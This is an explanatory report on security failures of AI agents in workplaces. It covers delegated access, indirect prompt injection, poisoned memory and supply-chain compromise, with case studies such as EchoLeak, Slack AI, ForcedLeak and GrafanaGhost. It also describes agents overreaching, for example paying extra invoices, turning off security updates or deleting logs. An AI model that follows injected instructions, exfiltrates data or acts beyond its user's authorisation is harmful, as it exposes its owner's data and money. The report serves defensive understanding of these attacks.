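# Data breaches, supply-chain compromise and unauthorised actions by AI agents in enterprise, government, healthcare and finance

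## What is an AI agent, and how can one cause a breach?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with some freedom to choose the steps. A language model takes in text and produces text, and is the same kind of software that runs a chatbot. A tool is a function that acts outside the model, such as sending mail, querying a database or making a payment. Organisations give agents these tools so that routine work does not need a person at every step, which gives the agents access to the same mailboxes, records and accounts as the staff they work for. A breach happens when that access is used for a purpose its owner never approved, and data or money ends up where it should not.

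The word "agent" had no settled meaning for years. Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settles on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where an LLM is a large language model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a similar definition. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. The notice covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

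### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a supplier writes to a company about an overdue invoice, and a clerk in the accounts department asks an AI system to check the invoice against the company's records and schedule the payment if it is right. A chatbot can explain how to check an invoice and draft a reply, but the clerk still has to open the mailbox, find the record and make the payment.

An agent does those things in a loop. The model receives the clerk's request and a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, description and the inputs it takes. It uses these to produce a short structured request containing the name of the mail-search tool and, as input, the supplier's name. The model cannot open the mailbox itself. The surrounding application intercepts the structured request, has the tool run and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation, according to the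 documentation of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting tools to models.

The conversation now contains the clerk's request followed by the text of the supplier's email. The model runs again on this longer conversation and makes a second request, for the invoice in the accounting database. The database returns the amount, the due date and the supplier's bank details. If these match the email, the model makes a third request, to schedule the payment. When the confirmation arrives, the model writes the clerk a summary and the loop ends.

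Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. If the amounts had differed, the model might have searched for an earlier email or paid the smaller sum. The supplier's words entered the same stream of text as the clerk's, so a model can mistake one for the other.

### What the clerk has lent

The mailbox, the accounting database and the payment system may well belong to three different services. The agent reaches each through a connector, a link that lets it use another service. Many connectors rely on an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard created by the AI company Anthropic. The server can run on the clerk's own computer or somewhere on the internet. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold rise within the year, and more than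 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's model, Claude. Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly, but the growth is clear.

To connect the mailbox, the clerk signs in at the mail provider and approves the link. The provider then issues an access token, a digital key that lets software act in the account without the password. OAuth is a standard for issuing such tokens. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, describes OAuth as the primary method for authorising agents under the protocol.

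The permissions that come with the token are the agent's delegated access. Anthropic says that in Claude's connectors, these permissions match what the user can already do on the outside service. A clerk who connects a mailbox for a task that needs only one email may therefore also give the agent access to any payroll correspondence in it.

Security engineers normally limit permissions to what the job requires, a rule called least privilege. The rule is hard to apply to agents because, as Booth and colleagues note, an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". They invite public comment on how to apply it. In practice, organisations often grant agents too much access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two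 examples: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Permissions can also become outdated while an agent is working. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that checks a permission at its first step and acts on it at its fifth, and adds that agent frameworks rarely check again. If a manager freezes the supplier's account while the agent is still comparing figures, the payment may go out anyway.

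The finance department may also have added a skill, a downloadable package of instructions and code that extends what an agent can do. Here it might set out the company's rules for approving invoices. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the model at first receives only the skill's name and description, and reads the full instructions if the task seems to call for them. It can also run a script from the package without the script's text entering the conversation. This saves computation, but it means the model may run code it has never read.

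### Four routes to harm

The clerk's agent can cause a loss by four routes, each easy to picture with an invented case.

An attacker may deceive the agent. For example, a supplier's email might contain a hidden line addressed to AI assistants that leads the agent to pay a stranger's account instead of the supplier's. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent treats them as its user's wishes. The attacker can do this without a password, as long as they can put text where the agent will read it.

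An attacker who steals an agent's access can cause a breach without the model running. *A thief copies the mailbox token from the connector company's server and downloads three years of the clerk's mail.* *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to agents, lists this abuse of credentials and delegated authority separately. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners trace such thefts to tokens that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. The audit logs record the thief's activity as permitted actions by a trusted identity.

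An agent can cause a breach when one of the components it relies on is compromised. *An update to the invoice-lookup server makes it send a copy of every record to an outsider.* The clerk's request was legitimate, and the model chose the right tool based on its description. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a malicious server can describe a benign tool and implement a harmful one. A server can also change its tools after the user has connected it. Skills carry the same danger. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill may direct Claude to exfiltrate data (transfer it out of a system without authorisation). These are all forms of supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through software or services they trust.

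An agent can overreach without any attacker being involved, going beyond what its user authorised because it misreads the request or pursues the goal too literally. *The clerk asks the agent to pay one overdue invoice, and it finds eleven more and pays them all.* The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the hypothetical example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they force a restart.

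NIST's notice groups the new risks differently but includes most of the same causes. It lists attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens security. NIST leaves out stolen access because it excludes risks that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. That omission makes sense for a research agenda but would be a mistake for the clerk's employer, since a stolen token exposes the same mail whether or not the theft is novel.

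A breach can involve more than one route. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an attacker misuses to do what they could not do directly. The compromised tool is the cause to record because it failed first, even though the harm came through the agent's excessive permissions.

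Another of their scenarios is harder to classify. A malicious insider tells a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. Deception is the closest match, because the insider misled the agent with what looked like an ordinary request. The attack used no hidden text, and it wasn't overreach because an attacker was involved.

All four routes differ from an attack in which criminals run their own agent, for instance to search a company's network for weaknesses. The victim gave that agent no access and may not use AI at all, so there is no delegated access to narrow or revoke. NIST makes the same distinction by excluding the misuse of agents for cyberattacks from its request. The distinction still applies if the criminals' agent uses a token stolen from the clerk's agent, because the victim still failed to protect access it had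 delegated.

### When a flaw is not yet a breach

Much of the public evidence about agents comes from researchers who attack them to find weaknesses. A demonstration is an attack shown by researchers, with no known victim. A confirmed incident is an event with real consequences that the affected party, the responsible company or an authority has acknowledged. An unconfirmed report is an allegation of a real event that none of these parties has acknowledged. These grades describe how much is known, not how severe the weakness is, so a demonstration can expose a worse weakness than a confirmed incident did.

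Severity scores make this difference harder to see. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The database scores a flaw's innate characteristics, but not those that change over time because of outside events. If a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, the database gives it a 10 by default, so a top score can reflect only a lack of information.

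One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The security firm Aim Security demonstrated that an email from an outsider could lead the assistant to retrieve internal data and send it out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 ("critical"), while the National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 ("high"). Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

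The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities under active exploitation. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's criteria include failed attempts to exploit a flaw, even against a decoy, but exclude scanning for the flaw or publishing a working exploit. An entry therefore shows that someone tried to exploit the flaw, but not that a breach occurred, because a breach requires that someone lost something.

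"No known exploitation" does not rule out an attack, because some of these attacks leave little for the victim to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related demonstration against a ChatGPT research agent in which the data would have left from the provider's side, so the customer's monitoring could have missed it. Incident counts may therefore be too low, although a demonstration does not itself count as an incident.

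### Sorting by loss instead of cause

*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) offers another way to classify these events. Zhang and Jiang argue that most safety tests check whether an agent will help a criminal hurt third parties, and neglect the harm an agent can do to its owner, the organisation that deploys it, grants it access and is responsible for what it does. Let $s_0$ be the state of the world before the agent acts, $s'$ the state afterwards, and $U_O(s)$ the value the owner places on a state $s$. Owner-harm occurs when $U_O(s') < U_O(s_0)$ and at least one of the agent's actions helped to cause the change.

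Their eight categories appear below with the example they give for each. The last column adds the route that best fits the example.

| Category | Example | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Injected text makes Slack's AI assistant reveal private tokens | Deceived agent |
| Infrastructure exposure | AI-written access rules expose production databases | Closest to overreach |
| Privacy exposure | A malicious calendar invitation makes Copilot forward sensitive mail | Deceived agent |
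| Inner circle leak | Samsung employees paste source code into ChatGPT | None: people sent the data |
| Asset destruction | Coding agents delete production files after vague clean-up instructions | Overreach |
| Exfiltration via tools | Copilot hides data in the addresses of images | Deceived agent |
| Hijacking | Planted memories steer an agent in later sessions | Deceived agent |
| Unauthorised autonomy | Air Canada's chatbot commits the airline to refund terms | Closest to overreach |

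The categories mostly name what the owner lost or how the data got out. There is no separate category for stolen access or compromised components. The formal definition explains why stolen access has none. When a thief uses a token directly, the loss need not result from anything the agent did, so the event may not count as owner-harm. A compromised component can fall within the definition, but the case would be categorised by its result, such as a credential leak, and the category would not show that a component was at fault.

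The labels are also less exact than the notation suggests. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge that one incident can belong to several categories, and the first author alone labelled all 450 scenarios in their benchmark. They present the Slack and calendar examples as real cases, but they describe the first as a security firm's disclosure that the assistant could be manipulated and the second as a demonstration by researchers, and they identify no victim in either.

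Their most useful point is that an action alone does not show whether it is a leak. Forwarding a message to an outside address is harmless if the owner trusts the recipient and a leak if the owner does not. To tell the difference, a safeguard needs information about what belongs to the owner, whom the owner trusts with it and which actions the owner has approved. Likewise, the clerk's payment request to the bank looks the same whether the account number came from the company's records or from a stranger's email.

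## How does hidden text make an agent act?

The model receives the clerk's request, the supplier's email, the developer's standing instructions and the database record as one stream of text. It reads the stream as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Any part of the sequence can therefore affect the model's output, which may include a request to the payment tool.

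The text affects the model whether or not it is hidden. Attackers hide it from the clerk, for instance by using white letters on a white background. The clerk sees the email as the mail program displays it, while the model receives the underlying text.

### One stream of text

Developers mark the source of each part of a conversation with tags that name a role, such as system, user or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order of authority, in which the developer's system text takes priority over the user's, and the model may use a tool's output as information but must never follow it as instructions. But the tags are only more tokens in the sequence, and the model has to learn in training how much weight to give them.

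To measure that weight, Ye and colleagues built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role it assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags, so the probes could learn only the tags' effect. They then tested the probes on a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. The probes gave those passages an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's, so the model was identifying the passages by their style. In another test, on one model, the probes gave text written in a user's style but tagged as tool output an 88% probability of being user text and a 9% probability of being tool output.

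Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the confusion causes the success. When Ye and colleagues reworded planted text to keep its argument but remove the style it imitated, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The probes need access to a model's internals, so for closed commercial models the only evidence for this explanation is their behaviour.

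A model can also resist an attack without knowing where the text came from, because it recognises a familiar trick from training. That defence may fail when the wording is new. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and every attempt failed. Training has clearly made newer models harder to deceive, but failed attacks can't show whether a model has learned to tell sources apart or only to recognise the usual tricks.

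Until 2023, research on attacking language models had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone else places instructions in material that an application is likely to retrieve. They showed that such instructions could steer Bing's chat assistant, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. An attacker could leave the text on a public web page or email it to the victim. The researchers compared processing such text to running a stranger's code, and observed that an attacker might need to state only a goal, since the model could work out the steps.

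The parent term, prompt injection, is a year older. Willison coined it by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts that both attacks turn data into instructions but thinks the analogy is dangerous because the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for language models. Database developers can use parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

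### The confused deputy

Programmers met a simpler version of this problem decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a lightly altered story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The engineers gave the compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, permission to write usage statistics to a system directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler used its own permission to open the file and overwrote the records.

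Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular write. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. To make the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to give it a capability for that file, which an ordinary user would not have had.

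The clerk's agent is in a similar position, since it can schedule payments and the supplier can't. But the compiler could at least identify which file name came from the user, even though it used the wrong authority to open it. The agent may be unable to identify whose request it is carrying out, so it has nobody to ask for a capability. This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do once confused.

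David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule taken from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. The clerk's agent would then lose the payment tool when it opened the supplier's email. That would stop the attack, but it would also prevent the agent from doing what the clerk asked, which was to read an invoice from outside and pay it.

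### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, attributes the danger of data theft to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The clerk's agent has all three if it can query the accounting database, read a stranger's email and send a reply. Text hidden in the email could then make the agent look up other suppliers' bank details and include them in its reply.

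Removing any one of these breaks the chain, though at a different point. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary email assistant. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, the stranger's instruction never reaches the model. But a trusted sender can forward a stranger's text or lose control of a mailbox, and an accounts department has to read mail from new suppliers.

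If the agent has no access to private data, for instance because it runs in a test environment, the hidden instruction may still take effect, but there is nothing worth stealing. This doesn't help the clerk, whose agent needs to see the records to check the invoice.

Most vendors limit how the agent can send data out. In Meta's example, the assistant may write only to trusted recipients, or a person must approve each draft. The agent might still collect the bank details, but they stay inside the company. Willison warns that there are almost limitless ways to send data out, including requests to web services, image loading and links that the user clicks. The planted text also remains in the conversation. Willison notes that OpenAI, on its help page for Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests, warns that an injection can still affect the accuracy of an answer. Even if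 the clerk's data were safe, the agent could still report that a false invoice matched the records.

### When the harm is an action

A planted instruction to pay a stranger does its harm when the payment goes through. No data has to leave the company, so blocking data from leaving doesn't prevent it. Removing private data doesn't prevent it either, as long as the agent keeps the payment tool. The same applies to an instruction to delete something. The attacker needs only a place to put the text and an agent that can change something.

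Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that his three conditions cover only data theft. Meta's broader version treats access to sensitive systems like access to private data, and changing a system's state like communicating externally. An agent may have no more than two of the three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The clerk's agent reads outside mail, can reach the accounts and makes payments, so under this rule it should not pay without approval.

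The clerk approving the payment has to compare the actual account number with the company's records, which would catch the substitution. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary, "invoice matches, ready to pay", is relying on the same model that the attacker may have deceived. Meta lists users who confirm a warning blindly as a way its rule can fail.

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but soon added a correction to *New prompt injection papers* about a gap in it. The rule treats an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state as safe if it has no access to anything sensitive, but such an agent can still do damage. For example, if an agent reads public comments and edits a company's public help page, a planted comment could make it delete the page or replace the support number with a fraudster's, even though the agent holds no secrets. One could class the help page as a sensitive system,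 but the rule would then work only if someone had identified in advance every system whose alteration could hurt the company or its customers.

### Memory as a carrier

A planted instruction normally disappears when the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts with a new sequence of tokens. It can last longer if the assistant has a memory. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT can save a user's preferences, details of past projects and explicit instructions, and use them in later conversations (Microsoft, 2026). If planted text leads the assistant to save a note, the assistant afterwards treats the note as the user's own wish. Greshake and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an attack could persist by copying itself into memory.

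Suppose the clerk's agent summarises a web page in March and saves a false note that the supplier has changed banks. In June it reads a genuine emailed invoice and pays the account in the note. An investigator who examines the June email will find nothing wrong with it.

An agent's memory also makes the conditions harder to count. Meta applies its limit within a session and allows an agent to start a new session with an empty conversation. But a note the agent saves in a session with untrusted content can reappear in one where it has private data and a payment tool. The limit works only if developers also treat the agent's memory as untrusted.

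Companies have already tried to plant memories in AI assistants as advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, telling an assistant to remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it. Websites put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance.

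These are attempts, and there is no count of how many changed an assistant's memory or a customer's decision. Microsoft found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. Unlike a hidden line in an email, the button puts the text into the user's own request, so even a model that could perfectly distinguish user text from retrieved text could still follow it.

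Hidden instructions can also spread through ordinary documents. In July 2026, Willison described a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which Copilot for Word followed hidden instructions in a source document and copied them into the new document it was drafting. If a colleague later used that draft as a source, Copilot could follow the instructions again, even without the original file. After Microsoft had had 144 days to work on a fix, there was still none that covered the whole class of attack.

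### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed data theft with all three of Willison's conditions present. The attack needed neither memory nor a payment tool. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed it from public material, mainly Aim Security's account, but did not reproduce it.

The attack began with an email from outside the organisation. It looked like normal business mail and had no malicious attachment. The sender needed neither an account with the organisation nor access to Copilot. Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the mail and files the employee can open and adding relevant passages to the model's input. When the employee later asked about an internal matter, Copilot could retrieve the outside email along with the company's documents. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the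 email or follow a link, but in Reddy and Gujral's account the employee did have to ask Copilot a question.

Copilot then followed the instructions in the email. It picked out sensitive details from the retrieved material and put them into a web address in its answer. When the employee's application displayed the answer, it automatically requested that address, which sent the details to the attacker's server. Copilot could not send email on its own, so someone reviewing its tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out. Nothing on the screen showed the employee that an outside email had influenced the answer.

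According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the attack could have taken anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the organisation's Microsoft services. SC Media lists Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats as possible sources. The loss would have depended on which employee the attacker wrote to, since Copilot can access only what that employee can.

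Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft privately. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May. Microsoft made the final repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, said the process took five months, which he considered very slow, and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty. Few details of the repair are public. Reddy and Gujral mention that Copilot now removes some links and embedded images from content arriving from outside, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict external communication.

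Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to cause "concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. That is too strong if it suggests a theft, because the only known attack was the researchers' own demonstration and no customer is known to have been affected. The demonstration was still serious, because the product was widely used and its default settings left it exposed.

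The repair closed this one attack path. Gruss argued that a lasting solution would need a redesign, because agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Organisations that did not want to wait could configure Copilot to ignore external email. This stops strangers from reaching Copilot by email, but it also stops Copilot from helping with messages from customers and suppliers.

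## Which workplace assistants have leaked data?

EchoLeak was one of a series of flaws that researchers found in workplace assistants between 2024 and 2026. The table lists other prominent cases. In each, researchers placed text where an assistant would read it and used it to extract business data. All are demonstrations of a deceived agent with no known victim. The last column gives the basis for saying so, which differs between cases.

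| Case | Untrusted content | Data within reach | Way out | Vendor's change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | Message in a public channel | Private channels the user could read | Link the user had to click | Patch, a day after publication | Demonstration; the researchers name no victim |
| Salesforce Agentforce ("ForcedLeak"), September 2025 | Public sales-enquiry form | Customer contacts, sales plans, internal messages | Image request | Block on untrusted web addresses; expired domain secured | Demonstration; data went to the researchers' server |
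| Microsoft Copilot Studio, April 2026 | SharePoint form | Customer data | Email | Official fix | Demonstration; Microsoft's status is "Not Exploited" |
| Salesforce Agentforce, April 2026 | Public sales-enquiry form | Sales leads | Email | Patch | Demonstration; no victim named |
| Grafana ("GrafanaGhost"), April 2026 | Text in log entries | Financial, customer and system data | Image request | Repair to image display | Demonstration, its ease disputed; Grafana Labs has no evidence of exploitation |
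| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("ReLeak"), December 2026 | Unread email | Work email, chats and files | Image request, file link or code | Three fixes | Demonstration; the researchers know of no exploitation |

### Slack AI and the private channel

Slack AI answers employees' questions by searching the private Slack channels they can read and all of their company's public channels, including those they never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes a test in which one user opened a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Another user had saved an API key, a password for software, in a private channel. When that user asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved both the key and the instruction, and the answer contained a link inviting the user to sign in again. The link's address included the key, so clicking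 it sent the key to the attacker.

The victim would have had trouble tracing the leak. Slack AI cited only the victim's own private channel as its source, and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results.

PromptArmor, a security firm, reported the flaw in Slack AI on 14 August 2024. Five days later Slack called the evidence insufficient, saying the information in the first video came from a public channel that any member may search. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but by PromptArmor's account the key was in a private one. PromptArmor then published its findings, and Slack announced a patch the next day, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

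As the word "insider" in that title indicates, the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, whereas anyone with an email address could have attempted EchoLeak. PromptArmor had not tested whether outsiders could carry out the Slack attack, but thought they might soon be able to, because Slack AI had just begun reading uploaded files and an employee might upload a document written by a stranger.

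### Forms that anyone can fill in

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Many of those records originate from people the company doesn't know. For example, a company can put a "Web-to-Lead" form on its website, and Salesforce saves whatever a visitor types as a lead (a possible sale). An agent that later processes the lead reads the visitor's text.

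The security firm Noma reported a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce, which it called ForcedLeak, on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma put instructions in a form, and the agent gathered customer data and placed it in the web address of an image. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* explains that the data went to Noma's server when the system displayed the image. Salesforce's rules restricting where such requests could go were out of date. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the company had to secure an expired domain that attackers could have exploited.

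A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. That blocks one way for data to leak, but an agent can still follow instructions in text written by an outsider.

In April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, reported that it had also used a public lead form to extract data from Agentforce. This time the agent sent the data by email, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026). Restricting web addresses would not by itself prevent that. Salesforce patched this flaw as well.

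Capsule found a similar weakness in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Text typed into a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, could trigger an agent's connected actions and make it email customer data to an attacker. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, shows that Microsoft had already published the flaw in January. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's assessment, which gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 and lists an official fix and the status "Not Exploited".

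Researchers who attacked a Copilot Studio agent in an earlier demonstration questioned how thorough such fixes are. They wrote for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that Microsoft fixed the flaw within two months, but their tests suggested that the fix mainly blocked the specific text they had used in the attack. They inferred this from outside, because Microsoft did not describe the fix.

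The same weakness can appear wherever strangers can write into records that an assistant reads. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) did this through the description field of a two-cent bank transfer.

### The dispute over GrafanaGhost

Grafana is an open-source program that displays data from many systems on shared dashboards. A company may use it to track its revenue, customer records and servers. It also displays logs, which can contain text from outside the company because a server may record the web addresses that strangers request from it.

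Noma found that Grafana's AI assistant could act on such text. The assistant tried to load an image from the attacker's server and sent company data in the image's address. Noma got past Grafana's check on image addresses and the model's initial refusals, according to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*.

Noma described the attack as automatic and invisible to the user. Joe McManus, head of security at Grafana Labs, rejected this, saying the user would have to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the malicious instructions, even after the assistant had pointed them out. According to a summary on daily.dev, Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and gave no visible warning.

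These accounts are incompatible, and each company has a commercial interest in its own version. The speed of the patch shows that the fault in the image display was real, but not how easily an attacker could have reached it. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust, which had no part in the research, told SecurityWeek for its *GrafanaGhost* article that the risk depends on whether an installation's AI features are on, whether it restricts outgoing traffic and how it handles outside data.

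Grafana Labs has found no evidence that anyone exploited the bug, and says no data leaked from Grafana Cloud, its hosted service. The statement about leaks does not cover organisations that run Grafana on their own servers.

### Copilot after EchoLeak

Security researchers continued to demonstrate attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in 2025. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. In August the security company Varonis presented CoSnitch, an attack that combined malicious links with planted memories, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched CoSnitch on its own servers.

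Cato AI Labs disclosed ReLeak on 3 December 2026. Like EchoLeak, it began with an unread email from an outsider, which Copilot retrieved to answer an employee's question. Cato found that the data could then leave in three ways, through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft's documented block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, an isolated environment, failed.

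Microsoft closed the three paths on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato knows of no affected customers, but that its researchers had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and concluded that "too little progress has been made". Microsoft has fixed each path that researchers reported, but they have kept finding others in the same product, which supports that judgement.

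### Searching the web for hidden instructions

In all these cases researchers wrote the planted text. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages a month, to find out whether anyone else was writing such text, and published its findings in April 2026. The archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login. Google first looked for phrases common in such attacks, then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. The early searches mostly found articles about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases.

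Much of the remaining text was not criminal. Some authors wanted visiting assistants to change their tone as a joke or add useful context to a summary. Some businesses wanted assistants to recommend them over competitors. Others wanted to keep agents away, and one site tried to send them to a page that never finishes loading.

Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and the example it shows is a website author's experiment. Several other pages contained instructions meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

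The number of pages in the malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33, or an increase of thousands. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because agents are now more capable, which makes them more valuable targets, and because attackers can use AI to reduce their costs. The forecast is reasonable, but the archive is only weak evidence for it so far.

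The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search the same week. Sewani examines ten live pages in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* but does not say how many pages Forcepoint searched. The pages' apparent purposes include stealing an API key, deleting files, diverting visitors and obtaining a donation. One page contains instructions for a payment agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others seem unlikely to be criminal, such as a page with instructions to write a poem about corn and another with instructions to insert the word "cows" into summaries.

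A month earlier Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had described twelve cases from its own monitoring. In its wider data, the most common purpose was to make an assistant produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's apparent intent because it has little information about which attacks succeed. It therefore rates a line telling agents to delete a database as "critical" even if no agent with access to a database ever reads it. Unit 42's list also includes the $5,000 payment page, so the two companies' totals can't simply be added together.

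Unit 42's best evidence of criminal intent is a page selling "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed ad-checking agent.

Zscaler, another security company, later documented two campaigns aimed at agents. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers also manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find the sites, so the campaigns are unlikely to have been pranks.

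### Has theory become practice?

Security companies often say that text planted in web pages has made AI agents carry out real actions. Sewani's ten examples contain only the planted text, with no record of an agent obeying it or of anyone losing a key or a payment. Sewani still concludes that the attacks are "not merely theoretical" and that in every case an agent reads the page and carries out a real action. Unit 42 writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique, but concedes that it can't confirm any success against ad-checking agents.

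Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, calls indirect prompt injection a "field-deployed threat" but presents a laboratory test on an email summariser with no safeguards. In late October, a month after Salesforce's patch for ForcedLeak became public, Varonis (2025) described the attack as "not theoretical" and "actively exploitable". Varonis was right that the attack had worked on a real product, but that does not mean a criminal had used it.

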